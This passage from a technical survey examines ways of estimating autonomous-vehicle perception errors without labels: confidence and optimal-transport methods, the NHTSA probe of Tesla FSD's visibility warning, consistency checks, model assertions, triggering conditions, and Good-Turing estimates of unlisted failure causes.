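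| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

These averages weight every level of true error equally, so a few badly degraded recordings can count as much as many mildly degraded ones. The confidence-based methods would probably look better on a typical recording, but the weighting suits a safety alarm, which matters most when the detector has deteriorated badly.

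The experiment also favoured optimal transport, because class proportions change much less for a radar monitoring fixed buoys than for a car. If the car were on a quiet street and all 100 cells in the example were empty, a detector that classified them all as clutter with a confidence of 0.95 would make no errors. The method would still assign 20 "target" labels and estimate an error rate of 23%.

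The estimate can also be wrong when the proportions are correct. Suppose the detector reports exactly 20 targets, each with a confidence of 0.95, but all in the wrong cells. It has made 20 false detections and missed 20 targets, for an error rate of 40%. The method assigns the "target" labels to the cells where the detector reported targets, so it estimates an error rate of 5%. A pedestrian detector makes the same two errors when it reports a litter bin as a pedestrian and misses the woman beside it.

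Zang and colleagues acknowledge that errors that leave the overall class proportions unchanged may be impossible to identify from the outputs, and that their analysis does not establish that the error rate can be recovered in general. They plan to test cases in which the proportions stay fixed while the error rate rises substantially. Until then, the low errors in the table apply to a detector whose mistakes mostly changed how many targets it reported.

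### Tesla's warning for poor camera visibility

Some cars have a built-in function that checks whether their cameras can see well enough. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. Tesla developed its "degradation detection system" when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The function is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Public documents do not show whether this self-check uses model confidence.

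The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating the function in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation later grew to cover nine crashes.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

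Failures of the detector and the monitoring function are not independent when they have the same cause. For example, glare that hides a car from the detector may also leave the monitoring function with an image that seems normal. The monitor is then least useful in the situations where the driver most needs a warning. However, the agency did not explain in its summary why the function failed in each crash, so the warnings may instead have come late because of a badly chosen threshold or a deliberate delay.

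The function's miss rate cannot be estimated from these nine crashes. Investigators selected them because something had gone wrong, so they exclude drives on which the function warned in time and the driver took over. But if the findings are correct, they refute a claim that the function reliably warns drivers in time.

Tesla began developing an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. By the same analysis, it would probably have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

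The total number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and includes both the original and updated versions of the function. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

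NHTSA's questions to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) are a fairly complete test plan for a function that detects when a system's view is obstructed. The agency asked how the system identifies an obstruction, giving confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It requested the function's thresholds, its counts of correct, false and missed detections, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data. It also asked for monthly mileage, which would help relate the number of crashes to the amount of driving.

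NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obstructed, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay. Even a correct detection does little good if the driver does not notice the alert. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

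Tesla can count missed detections only with evidence of visibility from a source other than the function, because the function's log contains no warning for an episode it failed to detect. People could label a sample of the video, or Tesla could measure fog density at a test site and record whether the warning appeared.

Little of Tesla's side of the argument is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the agency's public file were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgrade. On an April 2025 earnings call, the company said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. It has also written on social media that FSD "can drive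 in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has asked for the tests behind photon counting and has asked whether the whiteout statement matches what the system can do.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). By early December there was no news of a recall or of a decision to close the case.

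## Consistency checks across time, viewpoint and physical constraints

A *consistency check* tests a relation that correct outputs must satisfy whatever is on the road, so it can reveal errors without labels. For example, suppose a detector reports a cyclist in one frame, nothing in the next and the same cyclist in the frame after that. If nothing blocked the camera's view, the detector made an error in the middle frame.

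There are four main kinds:

- **Over time.** A car does not vanish for a tenth of a second or jump ten metres sideways between frames.
- **Under a harmless change of the image.** Brightening an image slightly should leave every box where it was, and mirroring the image should mirror the boxes. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.
- **Against geometry or a map.** A box around a visible car should contain lidar returns, and a pedestrian should not be four metres tall.
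- **Between vehicles.** Two cars with a clear view of the same patch of road should agree on whether anything is there.

### A cyclist who disappears for one frame

*Timed quality temporal logic* is a formal language for writing checks on a sequence of detections. A patent, Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, defines it. A summary of a related research project, CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, gives an example that needs no ground truth: if the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it should still classify the same object as a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, in the next five frames. With the window shortened to two frames, the rule is

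A temporal consistency check can require that whenever an object is classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, the same object remains classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 for the next two time steps. If C(x, id) and P(x, id) are the class and confidence assigned to object id at time x, this requirement can be written in temporal logic as □ ∀id@x. [ (C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □ y. ( (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 2) → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) ].

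C is the object's class, P is the detector's confidence, and id is the number tracking software gives the object. The box symbol means "in this frame and every later one". The part "∀id@x" takes each object in the current frame and stores that frame's number as x, and y is the number of the frame compared with frame x.

Here is the rule applied to five invented frames in which the cyclist disappears in the third:

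| Frame x | Output for the cyclist | Frames compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyclist, 0.82 | 1 to 3 | broken in frame 3 |
| 2 | cyclist, 0.79 | 2 to 4 | broken in frame 3 |
| 3 | no box | none | satisfied |
| 4 | cyclist, 0.85 | 4 and 5 | satisfied |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.81 | 5 | satisfied |

The rule must hold from every frame, so it is false for the recording as a whole. But frame 3, where the error occurred, satisfies it, because the rule only tests frames where a cyclist is detected. Only the detections in frames 1 and 2 reveal the miss. If the detector had missed the cyclist in all five frames, every frame would satisfy the rule for the same reason as frame 3, and the rule would be true for the recording.

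*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that can run such checks while the car is driving. One of its rules requires that an object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, also appeared in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. In the example, this rule raises an alarm in frame 4, when the cyclist returns. In a driving simulator, the tool took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. The experiment did not measure how many perception errors the rules caught.

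### Correct outputs can break a rule too

A violation proves an error only if correct outputs can never break the rule, and most rules written for streets have exceptions. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van appears in the middle of the image without having been visible in the previous frame. A detector that correctly finds her immediately, with high confidence, breaks the backward-looking rule.

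Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues handle hidden objects more carefully in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). Under one of their rules, if an object disappears anywhere other than near the edges of the image, it must have been close to another object that could hide it. They used this rule to check KITTI's human-made labels and found inconsistent "largely occluded" markings in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 frames, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames.

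Geometric rules also have exceptions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show two nuScenes frames in which a box marks a car hidden behind another and contains no lidar points. This breaks the rule that every box must contain at least one lidar point, but a designer may want such boxes from a system that keeps track of hidden cars.

Most of these rules also assume that the tracking software keeps the same number for the same object. If the detector finds the cyclist in all five frames but the tracker renumbers him in the third, the formula fails even though every box is right. The perception system has still made an error, but in the tracker.

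Engineers must also decide how strict a rule should be. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran a detector on six KITTI frames covering a fifth of a second. It classified a cyclist correctly in four frames, classified the same cyclist as a pedestrian in another, and gave no cyclist box in the sixth. The patent describes a looser rule, which its example recording satisfies, that also accepts a pedestrian box within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. Accepting such changes of class lets some dangerous errors through. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, according to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path.

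If a rule really has no exceptions, every violation proves at least one error, as disagreement between two detectors does.

### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into everyday machine-learning practice. A *model assertion* is any code that takes a model's inputs and outputs and scores how serious a suspected error is. One assertion in the paper counts objects that flicker in and out of a video, and another finds vehicles whose bounding boxes overlap in impossible ways.

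The assertions were tested on television news, traffic video, self-driving data and heart recordings. Each took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of flagged cases were real errors. Some of these errors were in the 10% of outputs with the highest model confidence, so an alarm based on low confidence would have missed them.

These percentages measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and not how many errors the assertions missed. An assertion whose 10 alarms are all correct has 100% precision whether the model made 10 errors or 10,000.

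Writing assertions by hand requires someone to think of each kind of error. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that instead learns from existing labels and models what normal data look like, then ranks unusual cases as possible errors. The researchers developed it after finding that the labels outside suppliers provided to a large autonomous-vehicle centre were often wrong. Its precision was up to twice that of the earlier assertions. However, the method may miss mistakes that are common in the existing labels, because it learns from those labels what is normal. For example, if annotators have always marked scooter riders as pedestrians, another rider marked that way will not be ranked as unusual.

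Assertions can also help to repair a model. When a detector misses a car for one frame, software can infer the missing box from the frames on either side and use it as a training label. In the 2020 experiments, such labels improved model quality by up to 46% in relative terms. But once a team trains a model not to flicker, or adds a tracker that fills the gaps, a lack of flicker is weaker evidence that the detector finds every object.

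### What "90% congruence" means

The *Cumulative Consensus Score*, from Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, is a metamorphic check that produces a number for each image:

1. Make nine slightly altered copies of the image, with small changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness or colour.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. For each pair of copies, match the boxes and measure their overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Overlaps of 0.5 or less count as zero.
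4. Average the overlaps of the matched boxes, then average over all pairs of copies.

Manoharan and colleagues report over 90% "congruence" between the consensus score and measures that use labels. Congruence is the share of images on which the consensus score and the F1 score favour the same one of two detectors. F1 is a label-based measure that combines the share of objects found with the share of reported boxes that are right.

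Manoharan and colleagues left out 870 of the 1,000 KITTI images in their main comparison because at least one of the two scores was too close to a tie. The scores favoured the same detector on 124 of the remaining 130 images, or 95%. They had used labels to set the cut-off for a tie. A less strict cut-off kept more images but lowered agreement to 75%.

The score contains useful information. In the same comparison, average confidence reached only 55%, close to chance, and the stability of the number of boxes reached 46%. But congruence with F1 varied between pairs of detectors. It was 91% and 89% for two other pairs, and 73% for a pair that should have been easy to compare, because one detector had trained for a single pass through the data and the other for fifty.

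Like any comparison of two detectors, congruence does not give either one's error rate, even when it is perfect. It also does not measure whether the score would reveal that a single detector had become worse.

The formula can miss errors that matter for safety. It averages only over matched boxes, so a pedestrian whose box disappears in half the copies may go unpenalized if a parked car in the same image keeps its box. The score also ignores class, so an object can be classified as a cyclist in one copy and a pedestrian in the next without penalty. If no copy contains a box, the score is zero whether the road is empty or the detector missed a pedestrian.

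Manoharan and colleagues also analyse a simplified case with one object, in which the detector is right on each copy with probability p, independently of the other copies. As with independent sensors, agreement then cannot distinguish a detector that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 10% of the time, because both give the same result on two copies 82% of the time. More agreement therefore implies more accuracy only if the detector is right more than half the time, as their proof assumes. This assumption may well hold for pedestrians on average but fail for people in dark coats at dusk. The actual score counts two empty results as disagreement, so missing an object in both copies does not raise the score, but this causes the problem with empty roads.

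### Estimating accuracy from discarded boxes

A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for an object, keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards the rest. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the discarded boxes as evidence, which avoids rerunning the detector on altered images.

Yoo and colleagues' method calculates two scores. The *reliability* score is high when many confident candidate boxes surround a confident final box, and it rises with accuracy. The *consistency* score measures how closely a low-confidence final box matches the area covered by its candidates, and a high score goes with worse accuracy. They explain that the detector is repeatedly placing boxes where there is no object, so in this case agreement indicates a persistent error.

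To turn the scores into an accuracy estimate, they fit a straight-line formula to labelled datasets:

estimated accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability.

The accuracy measure is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and places boxes more accurately. Yoo and colleagues used ten source datasets for vehicles and nine for pedestrians. They fitted the formula to altered images from all the sources except one, then tested it on unaltered images from the remaining source. In one version, they altered the images with ten kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and noise, at five levels of severity.

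The estimates were off by an average of 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.0 for the best earlier methods.

For vehicles, however, the detectors' true scores lay between about 26 and 44 on every dataset, so they are fairly easy to guess. Guessing the average of a detector's true scores on the other nine datasets would have given an error of about 5.2 points. The method's error was smaller (3.5 points) when Yoo and colleagues fitted it to an older collection of altered images, but larger (5.7 points) when they fitted it to the fog, snow and noise images.

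A constant guess is useless as an alarm because it never changes. Identifying a detector that is doing badly is a harder test of the method. On the tenth of vehicle images with the lowest accuracy, the average error rose to 13 points. A separate formula fitted only to very low-accuracy data reduced the error to 5.6 points, but to use it, a team without labels would first have to know that its detector was doing that badly.

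### Checks between vehicles

A parked van may hide a pedestrian from one car but not from another across the junction. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou et al., 2026) describes a system in which connected cars share their positions and the objects they detect. The system divides the area into a grid and works out which cells each car can see.

Several checks have been proposed for detections shared between connected cars. An object that a car reports must lie within that car's own field of view. A connected car must appear in the detections of any other car that has a clear view of it. Where two cars' fields of view overlap, the cars should agree on which grid cells are occupied and which are free. The number of conflicting cells indicates how serious a contradiction is, and a car that contradicts several others is more suspect than one that contradicts a single car.

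Antonopoulos and colleagues tested how well the shared grid describes a roundabout, but did not test how many errors these checks find. With accurate positions, the combined view of six cars identified 94% of occupied cells, compared with 82% for one car. When the cars' reported positions had a typical error of 2 metres, the six-car figure fell to 81%. Position errors can also cause false contradictions in the checks by putting one cyclist in two cells.

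Comparing a model's outputs from two viewpoints is a tougher test than comparing its outputs on an image and a slightly brighter copy. But two cars that run the same software may still make the same mistakes from different viewpoints.

### Errors that break no rule

All these checks are weak against a detector that is wrong in the same way every time. For example, it may miss a concrete block in the lane in every frame, or classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian from every angle.

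| Check | Block missed in every frame | Rider always classified as a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Satisfied: no box ever disappears | Satisfied: the class never changes |
| Altered image | Satisfied: no copy has a box | Satisfied: every copy has the same class |
| Geometry or map | Satisfied, unless the map includes the block | Broken only if the rider moves faster than a person can run |
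| Another vehicle | Broken only if the other car detects the block | Broken only if the other car recognises the scooter |

Counting violations can even favour the worse detector. A detector that finds the block in 40 of 50 frames will probably break the rule against flickering, and so score worse than one that never finds the block and therefore has no violations.

A team can infer a low error rate from few violations only if it knows what share of errors break the rule, and measuring that share requires labels. Suppose a detector causes 30 flicker alarms per 1,000 pedestrians, each for a different pedestrian it missed in some frames. If three-quarters of the pedestrians it misses trigger an alarm, it has missed 40 of the 1,000, but if only a tenth do, it has missed 300.

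The share of missed pedestrians whose detections flicker can also change with the light. Suppose that at sunset 30 pedestrians flicker and the detector misses another 10 entirely. An hour later, 15 flicker and it misses 60 entirely. The number of alarms has halved, but the number of pedestrians missed at least some of the time has risen from 40 to 75. A team that watched only the alarms would conclude that the detector had improved.

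### Landing on a runway of known size

A geometric check can expose a steady error if it uses facts that do not come from the detector. For example, when an aircraft lands by camera, the check can use the runway's length and width, which are fixed and on record.

Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, and the aircraft is lined up with it. The camera measures the angle between the left and right corners at the near end and at the far end. For small angles, distance is width divided by angle, so the landing system can calculate its distance from the near end in two ways:

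distance = 45 / near angle, and distance = 45 / far angle − 3,000.

If the angles are 0.030 and 0.010 radians, both calculations give 1,500 metres. If the software makes the runway look 10% too wide in every frame, the angles become 0.033 and 0.011, and the distances become 1,364 and 1,091 metres. The 273-metre gap reveals the error in a single frame, even though the outputs are consistent over time.

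The full calculation works similarly. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so two measurements are left over to check the rest.

The camera's precision limits the check. If each pixel covers 0.0001 radians, the far end of the runway is 100 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel changes the second distance by about 45 metres. The system has to tolerate discrepancies of roughly that size, so smaller errors go unnoticed. The check also fails if the aircraft has lined up with a parallel runway of the same dimensions, because both distances are then correct for the wrong runway.

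Geometry provides a much weaker check on streets. Pedestrians can be one to two metres tall, so a distance calculated from the height of a pedestrian's box could be wrong by a factor of two and still be consistent with a plausible height. The landing system can also expect a runway to be there, so a failure to detect one is a warning. A car with a detailed map can check for traffic lights in the same way. If the map shows a light ahead and nothing blocks the view, the detector should report one. This check doesn't work for pedestrians, because maps don't show where they will step off the kerb.

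## Triggering conditions and the search for where perception fails

Agreement, confidence and consistency are all properties of a detector's output, so checks on all three can miss an error that leaves the output looking normal. Engineers can instead list the conditions likely to make a sensor or a network fail, such as a low sun ahead of the car, and look for failures under those conditions.

ISO calls these circumstances *triggering conditions* and defines them as "specific conditions of a scenario" that can trigger a hazard. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes them as the start of a system reaction that leads to hazardous behaviour. Triggering conditions also include foreseeable misuse, such as a driver wrongly believing that the system is on.

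It is easy to confuse a triggering condition with the weakness it exposes or the danger it creates. For a camera facing a low sun, the terms apply as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A circumstance that starts the reaction | Low sun behind a pedestrian |
| Performance insufficiency | A limit on what the working system can do | The camera cannot capture a person against so bright a background |
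| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle then does | It brakes late |
| Hazardous scenario | The whole situation in which that behaviour can do harm | The car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h at sunset as a woman steps out |
| Sensor fault | Something broken, which ISO 26262 covers | The camera's image chip has failed |

ISO's 2021 draft used the term "performance limitation" instead of "performance insufficiency", and many research papers still do. The wording may change again, since ISO decided in October 2025 to revise the 2022 edition.

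Whether a circumstance is a triggering condition depends on the system. Fog may disable one lidar and barely affect another. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) therefore treats every listed circumstance as a *potential* triggering condition until tests show that the function performs worse with it than without it. The tests are also used to find the threshold, such as the fog density at which performance drops.

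### From low sun to late braking

Xing and colleagues divide a perception error into a chain of events. For low sun, it runs like this:

1. The sun stands behind a pedestrian and shines into the lens.
2. The camera receives more light than it can handle.
3. The image loses contrast and looks washed out.
4. The outline and texture that the network needs are missing from the image.
5. The network reports no pedestrian.

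How much harm a perception failure causes depends on the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². If it detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, it stops 19 metres short of her. If glare delays detection until 15 metres, it hits her at about 32 km/h.

When Xing and colleagues staged this condition with a self-driving road sweeper, the camera failed to recognise the pedestrian, but the lidar detected a stationary obstacle. The sweeper therefore tried to steer around the person instead of stopping, which is dangerous if the person walks on.

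Perception can also fail when the image is good but the object is hard to recognise. Xing and colleagues cite the 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera system did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, describes what developers should do with each kind:

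- **Known and hazardous:** test them, then improve the system or restrict its use, for example by keeping it off at sunset.
- **Unknown and hazardous:** search for them with random tests and long drives, so that they become known.
- **Known and not hazardous:** make this group as large as possible.
- **Unknown and not hazardous:** no action is necessary, although the search will turn up many of these too.

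According to ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, the standard's goal is to make encountering an unknown hazardous scenario sufficiently unlikely. Nobody can eliminate all such scenarios.

A scenario can be unknown even if every condition in it is familiar. A team may have low sun on its list but not know how a new camera responds to it. It may also have tested low sun and wet roads separately but never together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case in which several adverse conditions and a partly hidden stop sign delayed detection so much that driving became unsafe. There are soon too many combinations for any test programme to cover. A list of 87 conditions gives 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three, although some of these could never occur.

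### Finding conditions from sensor physics

The figure of 87 comes from Xing and colleagues' analysis of the road sweeper, which has one camera and two lidars. They used an *ontology*, a structured list of things, their properties and the relations between them:

1. List the possible sources of trouble. These are things the vehicle must react to, such as pedestrians, things it should ignore, such as leaves, and weather and light.
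2. Divide perception into stages. A lidar sends out laser light, which travels through the air, reflects off an object and returns to the sensor, and software then recognises the object.
3. Cross each property of a source with each stage, assuming the worst case. For example, a carton with a very unreflective surface greatly weakens the returning light and slightly reduces the number of returns.
4. Write down the conditions that follow, and rate each for probability and for how critical the resulting weakness is, on four-point scales.

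The 87 conditions came from seven sources, and Xing and colleagues tested 20 typical ones on a campus road. Fifteen caused unexpected behaviour. Two of these nearly led to collisions, which the safety driver prevented. In one, water droplets covered the lidar, and in the other, a thin rod stuck out over the road too high for the lidar to detect. Six others led to risky behaviour around pedestrians, five made the sweeper hesitate, and two were harmless.

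A success rate of 15 in 20 is impressive for a method that starts from a table of properties, but the 20 conditions were not a random sample, so the rate may not hold for the 67 untested ones. The analysis was also better at finding conditions than at predicting their effects. A streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night made no difference, although it should resemble low sun. The sweeper behaved riskily when traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, but merely hesitated when the pedestrian also wore clothes of a similar colour to the barrels.

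Physics explains only part of how perception fails. Of the eight conditions that led to near-collisions or risky behaviour, four, including a skateboarder and a person squatting beside the road, affected recognition rather than the sensor's raw data. Xing and colleagues concede that a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm is impractical, so they assume that it fails when an object's usual features are missing or altered. This assumption is a plausible guess about how a trained network behaves.

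Software can now produce many more candidate triggering conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates scenes for a simulator and saves each one in a file, so that engineers can reproduce the condition and trace it to a test result. The tool places objects on a simple grid instead of rendering realistic images, so it is probably better suited to testing for hidden pedestrians than for glare.

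### Finding conditions from data

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used recorded failures to identify possible triggering conditions that the experts had overlooked. They studied cars that a lidar detector missed, mostly on European motorways.

Their tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Experts drew the first version, which linked missed cars to three direct causes: other objects in the way (occlusion), cars partly outside the sensor's view (truncation) and reflections from the road.

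Adee and colleagues filled in the tables from 80% of the data and used the other 20% to look for surprising scenes. If the lidar rarely misses fully visible cars, for example, a scene in which it misses several is surprising. The method flags a scene when more than 5% of its objects have outcomes that rank among the rarest 5% in the first set of data. Experts then examine the flagged scenes, propose a new condition and add it to the network. If the condition helps explain the misses, fewer scenes should be surprising afterwards.

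In one round, the experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed cars and found a possible new condition in 33. Their suggestions included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars on a trailer. In some scenes, they suspected the labels were wrong. Adee and colleagues then tested three suggestions for which they had data and also tried removing truncation.

| Change to the network | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
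|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | −25% | Accepted |
| Add type of road (motorway or urban) | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | +29% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for the type of road was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 motorway points and only 863 urban ones.

Traffic density is a useful discovery, but it may not itself cause missed cars. Dense traffic does not weaken a laser beam, though it does put more vehicles in the way. Adding traffic density to the network also halved the number of surprising scenes for occlusion. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable missing from the network could explain the link between traffic density and missed cars.

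Data can also cast doubt on what experts expect. In a related analysis, Adee found that the lidar missed mostly hidden cars much more often than fully visible ones, but that road reflections made very little difference.

### Which steps need labels?

Listing triggering conditions requires knowledge of the sensors but no labelled data. Adee and colleagues' method, however, needs labels both to identify the missed cars and to record the conditions around them.

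In many cases, a team can measure how often a condition occurs without labelling any objects. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) attaches tags such as "braking" to driving data, searches for combinations of tags and counts how many times per hour each scenario occurs. For low sun, a team can use the time, the car's satellite position and its heading to calculate when the sun was in front of the camera, then check a weather record to confirm that the sky was clear.

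Counting how often a pedestrian stands in front of a low sun is harder. A team that relies on the car's own detector will undercount them, because low sun makes it miss pedestrians. Other conditions are difficult to define. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that each condition needs a unit, boundary values and a source of statistics, and that conditions depend on one another. Rain, for example, brings both wet roads and poor light.

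Showing that tests covered the listed conditions is mostly a matter of counting. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures coverage by dividing the number of scenario classes observed in test drives by the number in the model. With four kinds of weather, three of light and five of road, there are 60 classes, and a fleet that has encountered 45 of them has 75% coverage. The method also lists pairs of features that never occurred together in the drives, such as snow and low sun. But coverage measures only which classes the car encountered, so a car that missed a pedestrian in every class could still have 100% coverage.

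The team needs labels to show that the error rate under a condition is acceptable. Patel and Jung's statistical test of a detector under a given condition, for instance, relies on annotated cars. Staged tests are easy to label because the testers know where they put the pedestrian dummy. However, 300 runs with the same dummy at the same kerb are far from independent.

### How many causes are still missing from the list?

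ISO 21448 recommends several ways to search for triggering conditions but, as Adee points out, gives no argument that together they find them all. Statistics can help estimate how much they miss.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 perception failures and engineers have sorted them by cause. Some causes, such as low sun, appear hundreds of times, and 30 causes appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the share of further failures whose causes are not yet on the list is

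f₁ / n = 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%,

where f₁ is the number of causes seen once and n is the number of failures.

To see why, we can remove each failure from the record in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 1,999. It does for 1,970 failures but not for the 30 one-off failures. The cause is therefore new in 1.5% of these checks, and the next failure should have a new cause about as often.

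*STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to software testing, traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. The estimate is fairly precise for a sample of this size. A count of 30 could easily have been 20 or 40, which would give 1% or 2%. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) found estimators whose mean squared error is about a fifth lower than this one's.

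The unseen causes are probably numerous and individually rare, because a cause responsible for 0.15% of failures would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 2,000 failures. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses similar reasoning to calculate how many recordings a dataset needs in order to include every category above a chosen frequency. If thousands of rarer causes make up the remaining 1.5% of failures, fixing them one at a time achieves little, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them before deployment may be unaffordable.

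### What the 1.5% leaves out

The estimate covers only detected failures. Suppose that, alongside the 2,000 recorded failures, there were 500 that no check detected, all with causes missing from the list. If the same pattern continued, 530 of the next 2,500 failures would have unlisted causes, or 21% instead of 1.5%. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) likewise says that the rate of surprises works as a forecast only if "you're really looking".

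According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a test campaign has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper limit on the probability that the next input will expose one. This requires testers to notice errors when they occur, which is easier when a program crashes than when a detector misses a pedestrian on the kerb, because the miss may leave no trace.

The next failures must also come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. A record from the summer contains no failures caused by snow, and a new camera or software version can introduce new causes of failure. Monitoring the data for distribution shift may not reveal the change. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* argues that new kinds of failure can arise from changes in a system's behavior without any shift in its data distribution.

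The estimate also depends on how engineers sort and count failures. If they use only three causes, "light", "weather" and "obstruction", no cause will appear just once, and the estimate will be zero. Finer categories raise the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) divided recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 states by activity alone, and into 78 when it added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. Counting frames instead of events lowers the estimate, because if each one-off failure lasts ten frames, its cause appears ten times and no longer counts as rare.

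Even if the 1.5% estimate is correct, it is only the share of noticed failures that have a new cause, so how often a car meets a new cause also depends on how often it fails. A car with one noticed failure every 10 hours will meet a new cause about every 670 hours, and a car with one every 1,000 hours will meet one about every 67,000 hours.

### Strong evidence of danger, weak evidence of safety

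Triggering conditions are arguably the most dependable basis for finding failures without labels. Low sun washes out an image regardless of the network's output or confidence. Engineers can therefore use physics to identify failures that two cameras share or that persist in every frame, which agreement and consistency checks cannot reveal. In one of Xing and colleagues' tests, leaves covered part of the sweeper's camera. The camera no longer recognised pedestrians, but the sweeper kept driving because nothing monitored the sensor. An engineer who had considered leaves on the lens as a triggering condition would have known to test for this.

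The argument against relying on such a list is that it does not measure risk. Xing and colleagues list 87 conditions without error rates, and their ratings of probability and criticality are expert judgements. A longer list could mean that the vehicle is worse or that its engineers were more thorough. Calculating the risk takes both the frequency of each condition and the error rate under it, and measuring the error rate requires labels.

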